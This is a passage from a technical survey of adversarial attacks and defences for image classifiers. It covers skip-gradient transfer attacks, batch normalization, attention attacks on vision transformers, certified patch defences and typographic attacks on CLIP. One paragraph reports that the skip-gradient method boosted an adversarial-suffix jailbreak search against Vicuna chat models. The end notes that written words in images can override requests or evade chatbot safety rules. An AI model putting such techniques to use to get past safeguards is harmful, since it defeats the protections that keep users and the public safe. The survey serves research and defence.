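| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.9% | 60.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

Each layer in a DenseNet receives the outputs of many earlier layers, so DenseNet-201 has about 30 times as many shortcuts as ResNet-152, by Wu and colleagues' count. They conclude that more shortcuts make adversarial examples more transferable. The gap between DenseNets and ResNets fits this conclusion, but the results for the ResNets alone fit it less well. The method added 19 points for ResNet-34, which has 16 blocks, and 18 points for ResNet-152, which has 50. The eight networks also differ in depth and block design, so the comparison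 doesn't isolate the effect of the number of shortcuts.

The best decay factor was about 0.5 for DenseNets and 0.2 for ResNets. The best value depended mainly on the surrogate, so an attacker can tune it on any available target. Too much decay weakens the attack, because the shortcuts alone carry too little information about what distinguishes the classes.

The Skip Gradient Method also combines well with other attacks. One existing attack averages gradients over successive steps, and another randomly resizes the image before each step. Run together on DenseNet-201, these two attacks fooled each of seven ImageNet networks at least 71% of the time. Adding the Skip Gradient Method raised that minimum to 80.5%.

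*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to other architectures. A vision transformer's block has two modules, an attention layer and a small fully connected network, each with its own shortcut. The gradient therefore has the same form as before, and the attacker multiplies the slope of each module by γ. Inception V3 has no shortcuts, but its blocks contain parallel branches with one, two or three convolutional layers. The attacker multiplies by γ once for every convolutional layer, which gives the shorter branches more weight.

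With γ = 0.6, PGD's success rate against the plain convolutional network VGG16 rose from 45.0% to 58.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, from 16.3% to 21.0% with a vision transformer, and from 29.7% to 45.4% with Inception V3. The method also improved 34 other attacks in almost every test, and it worked on a network designed by an automated search.

Wang, Mo and colleagues also tried it on language models from 2023. Their attack searches for a string of apparently meaningless text that makes a chatbot comply with a harmful request when added to it. They used Vicuna-7B as the surrogate to search for a single string that would work on many requests. The attack's success rate rose from 10.5% to 48.5% on Stable-Vicuna-13B, but only from 2% to 6% on Vicuna-13B. These figures are averages of only two runs.

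The gain on Inception V3 suggests that the method benefits from short routes in general, of which shortcuts are the shortest. It is less clear why short routes help. Wu and colleagues think shortcuts preserve simple, low-level information that different networks share. Wang, Mo and colleagues found that stronger decay spread the attack over more of the image, and they proved that some decay improves the attack's direction in a model with two inputs and one block. The proof assumes conditions on the curvature of f that a real network may not meet.

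Adversarially trained models still resist the method fairly well. Attacks generated on DenseNet-201 succeeded 41% of the time with the method, up from 18% without it, against an Inception V3 trained on adversarial examples from several networks. Wang, Mo and colleagues found that the method raised PGD's success rate by at most 2.2 points against three more recent forms of adversarial training.

### Are networks with shortcuts easier to fool?

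Wu and colleagues exploited shortcuts in the surrogate model, which the attacker chooses, though they describe their finding as an architectural weakness. If a company removed every shortcut from its own model, an attacker could still use DenseNet-201 against it, as the results on Inception V3 show.

Wu and colleagues' results show no sign that skip connections make a target easier to fool. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and γ = 0.2, success averaged 62.9% against three targets with skip connections (DenseNet-201, SENet-154 and Inception-ResNet V2) and 61.9% against the three without them (VGG19, Inception V3 and Inception V4). Within each group, success ranged from below 50% to about 80%. The method also helps little when the attacker already has the target's weights, since plain PGD fooled ResNet-152 on 99.9% of images.

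A model can be a good surrogate for attacking other models without being easy to attack itself. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) showed this with adversarial training in *Defense That Attacks*. They built adversarial examples on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small networks, then used them to attack both versions of eight larger networks. The test used 2,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

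| Surrogates | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Lower accuracy means a more successful attack, so attacks built on the hardened surrogates worked better against both kinds of target. Each column compares two attacks on the same targets, but the two columns are not directly comparable because adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. If skip connections count as a vulnerability because they make a model a better surrogate, adversarial training would count as one too. Awad and colleagues do see a danger for everyone else, since publishing a hardened model gives attackers a better surrogate, and the same could be said of publishing a DenseNet.

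Only a few experiments address the target model itself. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) trained ResNets with and without shortcuts and measured how much the direction of the loss gradient changed when they added slight noise to an image. The direction changes little in robust networks. The shortcuts made almost no difference in a 20-layer network but a large one early in the training of a 56-layer network, which had nearly disappeared by the end. This measure of robustness is indirect, but the result agrees with Kent's finding that disturbances grow no faster in deep ResNets than in shallow ones.

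Skip connections may even improve robustness indirectly, by making it possible to train very deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNets of up to 638 layers on adversarial examples alone, and robust accuracy was still rising at that depth. Going from 152 layers to 338 raised it by 2.4 points.

### What batch normalization does

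During training, a network processes images in batches. For each neuron, a batch normalization layer takes the value h that each image produces, subtracts the batch's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation:

h̃ = g · (h − μ) / √(σ² + c) + b

Here σ² is the variance across the batch, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training sets the scale g and the offset b.

Suppose four images give a neuron the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is about 2.24, so with g = 1 and b = 0 the layer outputs −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the fourth image is replaced with one that gives 20, the mean becomes 8 and the standard deviation 7.07. The first image's output then changes from −1.34 to −0.85, even though the image itself is the same.

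A trained network often has to classify one image at a time, so its batch normalization layers normally use a mean and variance stored during training. Each of these layers then multiplies its input by one constant and adds another, and in many designs an engineer could merge both constants into the weights of the layer before it. A network with batch normalization can therefore often compute exactly the same function as one without it. If the network with batch normalization is easier to fool, it is probably because normalization led training to different weights.

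### Evidence from ordinary training

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained networks with and without batch normalization and attacked them with PGD or a close variant of it. SVHN, in the first row, is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The attack budgets differ between datasets but are the same within each row.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary accuracy without / with | Accuracy under attack without / with |
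|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8-layer convolutional | 92.6% / 94.5% | 27.1% / 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer convolutional | 87.9% / 88.7% | 52.9% / 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6% / 95.9% | 20.3% / 14.9% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 98.0% / 97.9% | 66.7% / 22.9% |

On MNIST, adding a single batch normalization layer lowered accuracy under attack by 44 points and did not improve ordinary accuracy. The WideResNet listed as "without" batch normalization still had one such layer, just before its output. This network was much less accurate under attack than the plain eight-layer network, but it was also far deeper and wider, and Galloway and colleagues left the role of its skip connections to future work.

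Batch normalization made it possible to train plain CIFAR-10 networks of 16 and 19 layers, which had failed to train without it. Under attack, these networks classified only 29% to 30% of images correctly, while an eight-layer network without normalization, trained on the same longer schedule, classified 55.6% correctly.

To check for gradient masking, Galloway and colleagues built adversarial examples on ImageNet networks with and without normalization and used each set against the other kind of network. Networks with normalization did worse, which they took as confirmation. But this comparison changes the surrogate (the network the examples are built on) along with the target. When the surrogate was an 11-layer network without normalization, deeper targets with normalization were five or six percentage points more accurate than matching targets without it. The order reversed when the surrogate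 had normalization. In both cases, targets of the same kind as the surrogate did worse, which is little evidence about masking.

Random noise is a better check because it needs no gradient. Batch normalization reduced accuracy under noise by 5.5 points on SVHN and by 6 to 12 points on CIFAR-10, but sometimes increased it on ImageNet.

Benz and colleagues found the same drop in robustness on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using PGD and another white-box attack. With an attack budget of one brightness step, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 got 49.3% right without normalization and 36.4% with it. VGG16 on ImageNet got 1.8% right without it and 0.6% with it. The effect is real, but removing normalization has little practical value as a defence, because an ordinarily trained ImageNet network is nearly defenceless against barely visible changes either way.

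The experiments also bear on the claim that larger images are more vulnerable. Galloway and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits and trained small networks with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Accuracy under attack at 56 and 84 pixels a side was 87.9% at both sizes without batch normalization, and 66.2% and 65.1% with it. Weight decay thus removed the effect of image size in both cases, but normalization still lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. This suggests that weight decay can keep Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' square-root rule from applying to trained networks, at least on digits.

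### Why normalization might do this

Galloway and colleagues argue that batch normalization destroys information. At the start of training, it gives every neuron the same mean and variance across the batch, so differences in mean and variance can no longer help separate the classes. It also makes an image's representation depend on the rest of the batch, as in the four-image example, and stacking these layers amplifies the effect. They cite an earlier proof that the gradient grows exponentially with depth when many of these layers are stacked.

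Batch normalization's dependence on other images cannot fully explain why it reduces robustness. Benz and colleagues tested three alternatives that calculate the mean and variance within each image, and all three reduced robustness too. Under a small ℓ2 attack, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50's accuracy was 29.2% with no normalization, 9.2% with batch normalization, 10.8% with instance normalization, 7.2% with layer normalization and 6.4% with group normalization. Transformers use layer normalization, but Benz and colleagues tested it only in convolutional networks.

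Benz and colleagues suggest that batch normalization makes a network easier to attack by helping it learn fragile patterns. These patterns predict an image's class as genuinely as sturdier ones do, but a small change to the image can reverse them. The researchers built a training set in which only fragile patterns matched the labels. A ResNet-18 without batch normalization never did better than guessing, while one with it began to learn after about 25 passes through the data.

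They also built a dataset in which the robust patterns pointed to one class and the fragile patterns to another. With batch normalization, the network's predictions first followed the robust patterns, matching them on about 80% of test images, and later mostly followed the fragile ones. Without batch normalization, the predictions followed the robust patterns throughout.

This fits the small gains in ordinary accuracy, since fragile patterns are useful when nobody is attacking. It doesn't explain why batch normalization makes those patterns easier to learn. Faster or steadier training alone doesn't explain it, because skip connections also help training but had little lasting effect on Benz and colleagues' gradient measure.

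### What happens under adversarial training

When Benz and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network only on adversarial examples, batch normalization had no effect on its robust accuracy. They reason that such training already discards the fragile patterns.

Batch normalization can again cause problems when developers train on a mix of ordinary and attacked images, which they do to preserve accuracy on ordinary ones. Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255, then tested it with 2,000-step PGD attacks, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. The network classified 20.9% of the attacked test images correctly after training on an equal mix and 39.2% after training on attacked images alone. The two kinds of image produced clearly different means and variances inside the network, so a single set of normalization statistics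 described neither well.

The mixed network reached 38.3% when each kind of image had its own batch normalization layers and all other weights were shared. It reached 39.0% when group normalization replaced batch normalization, so normalization itself was not the obstacle here.

Separate layers also create a problem, because images reach a deployed network without labels showing whether they have been tampered with. Xie and Yuille's network got about 79% of ordinary images right with the layers for ordinary images, but only 64.4% with the layers for attacked images, which it needs to be robust. Training on the mix also did no such damage at a budget of 8, or on small datasets.

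In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced batch normalization with a ResNet variant that standardises its weights to keep the network's numbers in range. They trained it on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked ImageNet images, at a budget of 8. The variant got 74.1% of ordinary images right and 9.4% under a shortened AutoAttack, compared with 59.3% and 6.2% for a 50-layer network with batch normalization.

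The gain in ordinary accuracy is large, but the network still misclassified more than 90% of attacked images. Most of the gain probably came from something in the redesign other than removing batch normalization. In a 26-layer network, instance normalization, which normalizes each image separately, raised ordinary accuracy from 52.7% to 56.8%, whereas the redesigned network reached 70.1%.

*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) treats the shift that adversarial images cause in a batch normalization layer's statistics as part of the problem, and proposes a new form of normalization.

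The source of the mean and variance also matters for a different kind of attack. Batch normalization adds no new means of attack when it uses stored statistics. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that some methods for handling blurred or noisy photographs replace the stored statistics with new ones computed from the incoming images. If such a system put several users' images in one batch, one user's image could change another's result.

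Removing batch normalization also makes a network a better surrogate. When Benz and colleagues used an ImageNet ResNet-50 to attack Inception V3, the success rate rose from 34.2% with batch normalization to 72.1% without it. As with adversarial training, the change also made the surrogate itself harder to fool. Under a small ℓ2 attack, it classified 28.0% of images correctly without batch normalization, compared with 19.5% with it.

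## Self-attention in image classifiers

A convolutional network such as a ResNet processes an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods. In a vision transformer, a component called self-attention lets any part of the image influence any other part from the first block onwards. Early studies reported that self-attention made classifiers harder to fool. When the two kinds of network are trained comparably, most of the difference disappears for attacks that make small changes across the whole image. When an attacker fully controls one small region, self-attention gives them a new way to attack, but it also means one kind of defence needs much less computation.

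### How attention mixes an image

A typical vision transformer, or ViT, cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called image patches. The first layer multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by learned weights to produce a list of numbers, called a token. The network adds a code for the patch's position to each token, and usually includes one extra token, the class token, which gathers information used to classify the image. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block uses attention to mix information between tokens, then processes each token separately.

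An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the second token's value reaches the first. For token i, with d numbers in each key,

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ multiplies matching entries of the query and the key and adds up the results. Dividing it by √d gives a score. A softmax then turns the scores for token i into weights aᵢⱼ. Its exponentials make every weight positive, and its division makes the weights add up to 1. Most layers run several of these calculations, called heads, side by side.

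Suppose an image has three tokens, which show a cat's ear, its fur and a wall. Their values, as evidence for "cat", are 2, 1 and 0. If a query's scores with the three keys are 1, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the scores are 2.72, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives the weights 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155. The output is 0.422 × 2 + 0.422 × 1 + 0.155 × 0, or about 1.27.

### A dispute about fair comparisons

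The first comparisons, in 2021, favoured transformers. Shao and colleagues reported that convolutions could make a network less robust to attacks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported that transformers handled corrupted and unusual images much better than convolutional networks, provided the transformers had trained on enough data. Bai, Mei and colleagues objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) that these comparisons were unfair. They had typically compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters to a transformer with about 86 million. The networks also differed in their training data, training time and augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

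Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. After 100 passes through the ImageNet training data, both classified about 77% of ordinary images correctly. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, the transformer got 22.1% right and the ResNet 17.8%. At 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet, both scored zero.

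Adversarial training at that budget raised the transformer's robust accuracy to 35.50% and the ResNet's to only 26.41%. The ResNet's layers used ReLU, a rule that replaces every negative number with zero and whose graph has a sharp corner. Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, the smooth curve that transformers use. With only that change, the ResNet's robust accuracy rose to 35.51%.

The two networks still used different training recipes, because the ResNet's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) and became unstable with the transformer's strong augmentation. The transformer itself scored about 4% under a five-step PGD attack until Bai and colleagues phased in the augmentation over the first ten passes, which raised the score to about 44%. Their result shows that a ResNet can match a transformer of the same size, but it doesn't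 isolate the effect of attention, because no single recipe suited both networks.

Training also explained the transformer's apparent advantage against pasted patches of texture. Without adversarial training, the transformer DeiT-S classified 47.7% of images correctly when four patches covered at most 10% of each image, and ResNet-50 classified 19.7% correctly. But DeiT-S's training included CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix and one other kind of augmentation reached 52.4%.

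Transformers kept their advantage on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs taken in difficult conditions, the transformer DeiT-S got 12.2% right, while ResNet-50 got 6.3% with the best of several training recipes. A ResNet-50 trained to copy the transformer's outputs got only 5.2%, whereas a transformer trained to copy a ResNet got 10.9%. A hybrid that fed the output of a small ResNet into a small transformer scored between the two pure designs. The gap narrowed with longer training and a larger ResNet. After 300 passes through the training data, DeiT-S scored 19.2% and ResNet-101, which was about as accurate on ordinary images, scored 17.6%. Attention seems to help with images that are unusual by accident, but these results are weak evidence about images that an attacker has optimised.

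### Adversarially trained networks since 2023

Later comparisons included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, and Swin, a transformer that limits attention to windows within the image. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained ViTs and ConvNeXts of similar sizes with similar methods. They also tried replacing the first layer of a standard ViT, which handles each square of the image separately, with four small convolutional layers. Each of these halves the image's height and width, so the later blocks still receive 196 tokens. For ConvNeXt, which starts with smaller squares, they used two convolutional layers.

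*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for four existing networks. The table shows their accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Passes through the data | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22.1 | 300 | 44.0% | Singh and colleagues |
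| ViT-S, convolutional first stage | 22.8 | 300 | 48.1% | Singh and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | 300 | 48.6% | Singh and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional first stage | 28.6 | 300 | 49.5% | Singh and colleagues |
| ViT-B, convolutional first stage | 87.1 | 250 | 54.7% | Singh and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional first stage | 88.8 | 250 | 56.1% | Singh and colleagues |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | fewer than 300 | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |
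| ViT-B | 86.6 | 300 | 49.7% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 300 | 60.1% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 300 | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |

ConvNeXt beats ViT at similar sizes, but Swin-L, a transformer, has the highest score, leading ConvNeXt-L by 22 of the 1,000 test images. The training recipe can matter more than the architecture. Singh and colleagues list two earlier results for the same ViT-B design, 43.0% after 90 training passes and 53.5% after 300. That gap is wider than any in the table between a transformer and a ConvNeXt of similar size. ResNet-101's low score partly reflects its shorter training and older optimiser.

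Singh and colleagues trained all their networks against ℓ∞ changes, and the convolutional first stage helped most against attacks not used in training. Under an ℓ2 attack, it raised the accuracy of ViT-S from 37.5% to 50.4% and that of ConvNeXt-T from 38.0% to 48.4%, while adding at most 0.7 million parameters. Singh and colleagues say it is an open question why the new stage helps so much. Among the larger networks, the hybrid ViT-B did better than the matching ConvNeXt-B under the ℓ2 attack (56.3% versus 49.1%) but slightly worse under the ℓ∞ attack, so they declare no clear winner.

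Many developers adapt an existing network to a small dataset instead of training one from scratch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks of 5 to 90 million parameters on six such tasks. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, and hybrids of convolution and attention also looked promising.

Robust accuracy is a narrow measure, whichever type of network a developer chooses. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of their four networks disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On images designed to make it disagree with another network, each network matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of other people matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time.

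### Adversarial patches that fill a token

An adversarial patch is a small region that the attacker may change freely, like a sticker on a road sign. Its effect on a transformer depends on how it lines up with the image patches. In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021) found the 16 by 16 pixel square of each image with the largest gradient and altered it. On 300 ImageNet images attacked this way, a ViT classified 13.6% correctly, DeiT 17.3%, ResNet-50 19.9% and ResNet-101 49.5%. ResNet-50's lead over DeiT could be chance, so most of the evidence for a difference between the transformers and the ResNets comes from ResNet-101.

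Tests that vary the size of the adversarial patch give better evidence. When Joshi and colleagues used five patches smaller than a token, transformers did as well as ResNets or better, but ResNets did better as the patches approached the size of a token. In another test, the attack could alter five whole tokens, but only by one brightness step per pixel. The ViT's accuracy fell to 15.3% and DeiT's to 6.3%, compared with 31.2% for ResNet-50. However, a Wide ResNet scored 11.6%, so convolution alone does not protect a model.

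One possible explanation is the way a transformer makes tokens. An adversarial patch that fills one of the image squares that become tokens determines everything in that token except its position code, whereas a smaller patch leaves some of the original image in it. The first attention layer can then carry the token's content to every other token. A small convolutional filter passes content only to nearby positions, so it takes many layers to cross the image.

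An attack that could choose 256 single pixels anywhere in the image did more damage than one that filled a token. It reduced the ViT's accuracy to 6.0% and ResNet-50's to 14.0%. Joshi and colleagues point out that scattered pixels are harder to control in the physical world than a patch.

### Drawing attention to one token

An attacker who controls one token can change both its value and how much weight it gets. In the three-token example, changing the wall's value from 0 to −3 lowers the output from 1.27 to 0.80, which still favours "cat". If the attacker also raises the wall's score from 0 to 5, the wall gets 96% of the weight and the output falls to −2.84.

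Ordinary gradient attacks tend to miss the second route. If the wall's score starts at −5, its weight is about 0.001, and raising the score by 1 lifts the weight only to about 0.003. The gradient therefore does little to push the score higher, even though a score of 5 would do severe damage. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found that in trained vision transformers, the part of the gradient that ran through the weights was typically about a twentieth of the part that ran through the values. The effect resembles gradient masking, but it comes from the standard softmax rather than a deliberate defence.

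In trained networks, the queries often lie close together in one cluster and the keys in another, some distance away. If an attacker moves a single key into the cluster of queries, it becomes the best match for nearly all of them. In a simplified model, Lovisotto and colleagues found that this takes a smaller change when the keys have more dimensions, when the inputs are further from zero on average, and when the query and key weights are larger. Training makes those weights much larger. In the first layer of ViT-B, they could multiply an input's length by at most 0.8 at their random starting values and by at most 61 after training.

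Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term to the attacker's loss that rewards high scores between the queries and the key of the attacked token. It uses the scores before the softmax, which avoids the softmax's small gradients. It covers all heads and layers, giving more weight to those where it is succeeding. They tested a single 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top-left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images, where it filled exactly one token.

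| Network | No attack | Ordinary patch attack | Attention-Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 39.8% |

The gap between ViT-B and ResNet-50 does not depend on the new loss, because the ordinary attack had already caused most of the drop in accuracy. Training also matters, since ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture but were trained differently. Lovisotto and colleagues used pretrained networks and did not match their training methods. They also note that a patch in the centre of the image could harm a convolutional network more than one in the corner. A weak test would have hidden much of the problem, since a random-search attack left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy.

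Attention-Fool made a bigger difference to DETR, an object detector that passes an image through a convolutional network and then a transformer. The test used a version built on ResNet-101 and a patch near the corner that covered less than 0.64% of the image. An ordinary attack cut average precision from 54.4 to 31.8 out of 100. When the attack also targeted attention in the first transformer layer, the score fell to 2.1. Lovisotto and colleagues left out detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the lost objects were elsewhere in the scene. The test covered only 100 images, but it shows that attention can let a small patch hide objects far from it.

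Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, show that the success of patch attacks can vary widely within one architecture. They attacked four ViT-B networks with different pre-training, using patches that imitated creased clothing. The patches made one network miss a person 40.0% of the time and another 99.97% of the time. However, the patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, and the study included no convolutional classifier for comparison.

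### Does it help to spread attention out?

If a single dominant token is dangerous, a network that spreads its attention over many tokens might be safer, as Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) argue in *PatchGuard* for networks that look for defects in products and abnormal tissue in medical scans. For example, two tokens might each give a weight of 0.6 to their own value and 0.4 to the other's. If an attacker raises one value by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the changes mostly cancel, so one output rises by only 0.2 and the other falls by 0.2. To move the outputs by 1 in opposite directions, the attacker has to change the inputs by five times as much. If each token attended only to itself, nothing would cancel, and input changes of 1 would be enough.

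But if the attacker raises both values by 1, both outputs rise by 1 however evenly the attention is spread. An attacker who can alter the whole image can look for changes that add up. The example also holds the attention weights fixed, but Attention-Fool works by changing them. Nafez and colleagues' derivation includes a term for changes in the weights, but their conclusion is based on the original weights. It also gives an upper limit on the size of the change the attacker needs, whereas a guarantee of safety would require a lower limit.

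To test the idea, they sorted brain scans into five groups by how many tokens each token attended to, on average, in the last layer. They then attacked the scans with PGD. The network's ability to locate abnormal tissue declined less on scans where attention was more widely spread. This held for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, which spread its attention more. However, the groups may also have differed in other ways that affected how easy the scans were to attack.

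PatchGuard adds a term to the training loss that rewards widely spread attention. Nafez and colleagues tested it on MVTec AD, a collection of product photographs, and measured how often a defective item got a higher abnormality score than a defect-free one, where guessing gives 50%. Under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255, PatchGuard scored 71.1% and the best of ten earlier methods scored 13.7%. On unaltered images, PatchGuard scored 88.1%, while several of the others exceeded 99%. PatchGuard is also trained adversarially on artificial defects, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from attention.

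Spread-out attention may also be a side effect of adversarial training instead of the reason it works. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer with one attention layer, on data in which one token carries the signal and the rest carry noise. It proves that adversarial training with moderately large changes to the input leaves the attention weights nearly equal, because the attacks cancel out what the layer would have learned about which tokens to attend to. The network then behaves like a linear model. It can still be robust if the signal is strong enough, but its attention layer contributes almost nothing. With smaller changes, attention learns normally.

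### Certified defences against patches

A certified defence proves that no adversarial patch up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer for a given image. The proof covers every pattern the attacker could put in the patch, so knowing the design does not help. One such method, derandomized smoothing, classifies the image from one narrow strip at a time and takes a vote among the results. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) gives the formula for how many strips a patch can overlap.

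If an image is 224 pixels wide and a strip 20 pixels wide starts at each pixel column, wrapping around at the edge, there are 224 strips, each with one vote. An adversarial patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 of them. At worst, the attacker moves 51 votes from the leading class to the runner-up, which closes a gap of 102. If the vote was 170 to 40, the gap is 130, so the patch cannot change the answer.

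This method needs hundreds of classifications for each image, and the classifier has to recognise objects from strips. A convolutional network normally processes the blank area around the strip as well, but a transformer can drop the tokens for blank squares. A 20-pixel strip touches two or three of the 14 columns of squares, which leaves 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so with 28 tokens it makes about a forty-ninth as many comparisons as with all 196.

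*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) applies smoothing to vision transformers. Changes to the network and the voting procedure made smoothing up to about a hundred times faster, and only two to five times slower than an ordinary ResNet. Accuracy on unaltered images was about the same as that of undefended models. Self-attention lets one token affect all the others, but it also lets the model leave tokens out with little computation.

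The proven protection is still modest. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) lists a robust accuracy of 39% on ImageNet for a smoothed ViT-B against patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. It lists 62.1% for PatchCleanser, a certified defence that masks parts of the image and works with any classifier, so certification does not depend on attention. A guarantee against one patch also does not cover several patches in different places.

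### Filters for suspicious regions

Khanal and colleagues designed Filtered-ViT to resist attacks that use several patches at once. Before smoothing, it replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its neighbours, which suppresses outlying values. With four patches, each covering 1% of the image, it classified 46.3% of images correctly, compared with 31.2% for Salman and colleagues' smoothed transformer. With one patch of that size, the scores were 53.2% and 43.8%.

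In these tests, the patches were in the corners of the image, and Khanal and colleagues report no attack designed to get past the filter. The filter may also weaken the guarantee it builds on. Its weights can depend on an attention map of the image, so a patch might affect filtered pixels outside its own area, and the count of affected strips would then be too low. It is also puzzling that the reported accuracy on images without patches falls from 85.1% to 79.8% as the number of patches rises from one to four.

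STRAP-ViT defends a vision transformer without retraining it. It measures how far the numbers in each token depart from a reference computed from clean images, then applies a random combination of transformations to each of the most unusual tokens (usually two to eight of them). On ImageNet images with a 40 by 40 adversarial patch, it raised a ViT-B's accuracy from 3.6% to 78.8%, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.4 points.

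Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. They forced the patch to look no more unusual than the most unusual token in a clean image, and they optimised it to remain effective under the random transformations. They report that this lowered accuracy by at most 15 points compared with no attack. They do not break the result down by patch size or dataset, and other results in the paper contain errors. One accuracy is 100.3%, and the results for two, three and four patches are identical to those for a different attack that uses a single patch. The defence needs an independent adaptive test before anyone relies on it.

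## Written words that fool image models, and the internal artifact that blocks them

Some image classifiers learn from captions instead of a fixed list of labels, so they need a second network to process the text. The second network lets an attacker change the classifier's answer by writing a word on the object. In vision transformers, a few tokens stop describing their part of the image. One defence hides the written word from the model by shifting this behaviour to the tokens that cover the word, but painting over the word works equally well.

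### How CLIP matches pictures with words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder, often a vision transformer, that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder that turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Training on captioned images pulls the lists of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, so pictures and phrases end up in one shared space. To classify a photograph, a user types in some possible labels, and CLIP picks the one whose list is closest to the photograph's.

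Suppose each list has two numbers and a length of 1. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results then measures how close two lists are. If "cat" is (1, 0), "goose" is (0, 1) and a photograph of a cat is (0.96, 0.28), the photograph scores 0.96 for "cat" and 0.28 for "goose". Putting a note that reads "goose" on the cat might move the image to (0.6, 0.8), which changes the answer to "goose".

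A typographic attack fools an image model by adding written words to the image. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) attributes the weakness to training on images and text together. Captions often repeat words that appear in a picture, so being able to read helps the image encoder during training. The text encoder isn't fooled, since the attacker changes only the image. The attacker can write the words with a pen and doesn't need gradients, and accuracy under PGD does not measure this risk.

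The RTA-100 test set contains 1,000 photographs of objects with handwritten notes that name a different class. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on these photographs. The models identified between 50.3% and 61.0% of the objects correctly and answered with the written word for 30.8% to 45.8%. The smallest model answered with the written word least often and the second largest did so most often, so extra size did not solve the problem.

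Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, found the same weakness in a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, adding misleading text lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. To find where OpenCLIP models process the text, they also trained a linear classifier on the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the written word rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifier could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

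Many chat models use this kind of encoder, so images give attackers another way to override a user's request or get past a model's safety rules.

### Tokens that stop describing their part of the image

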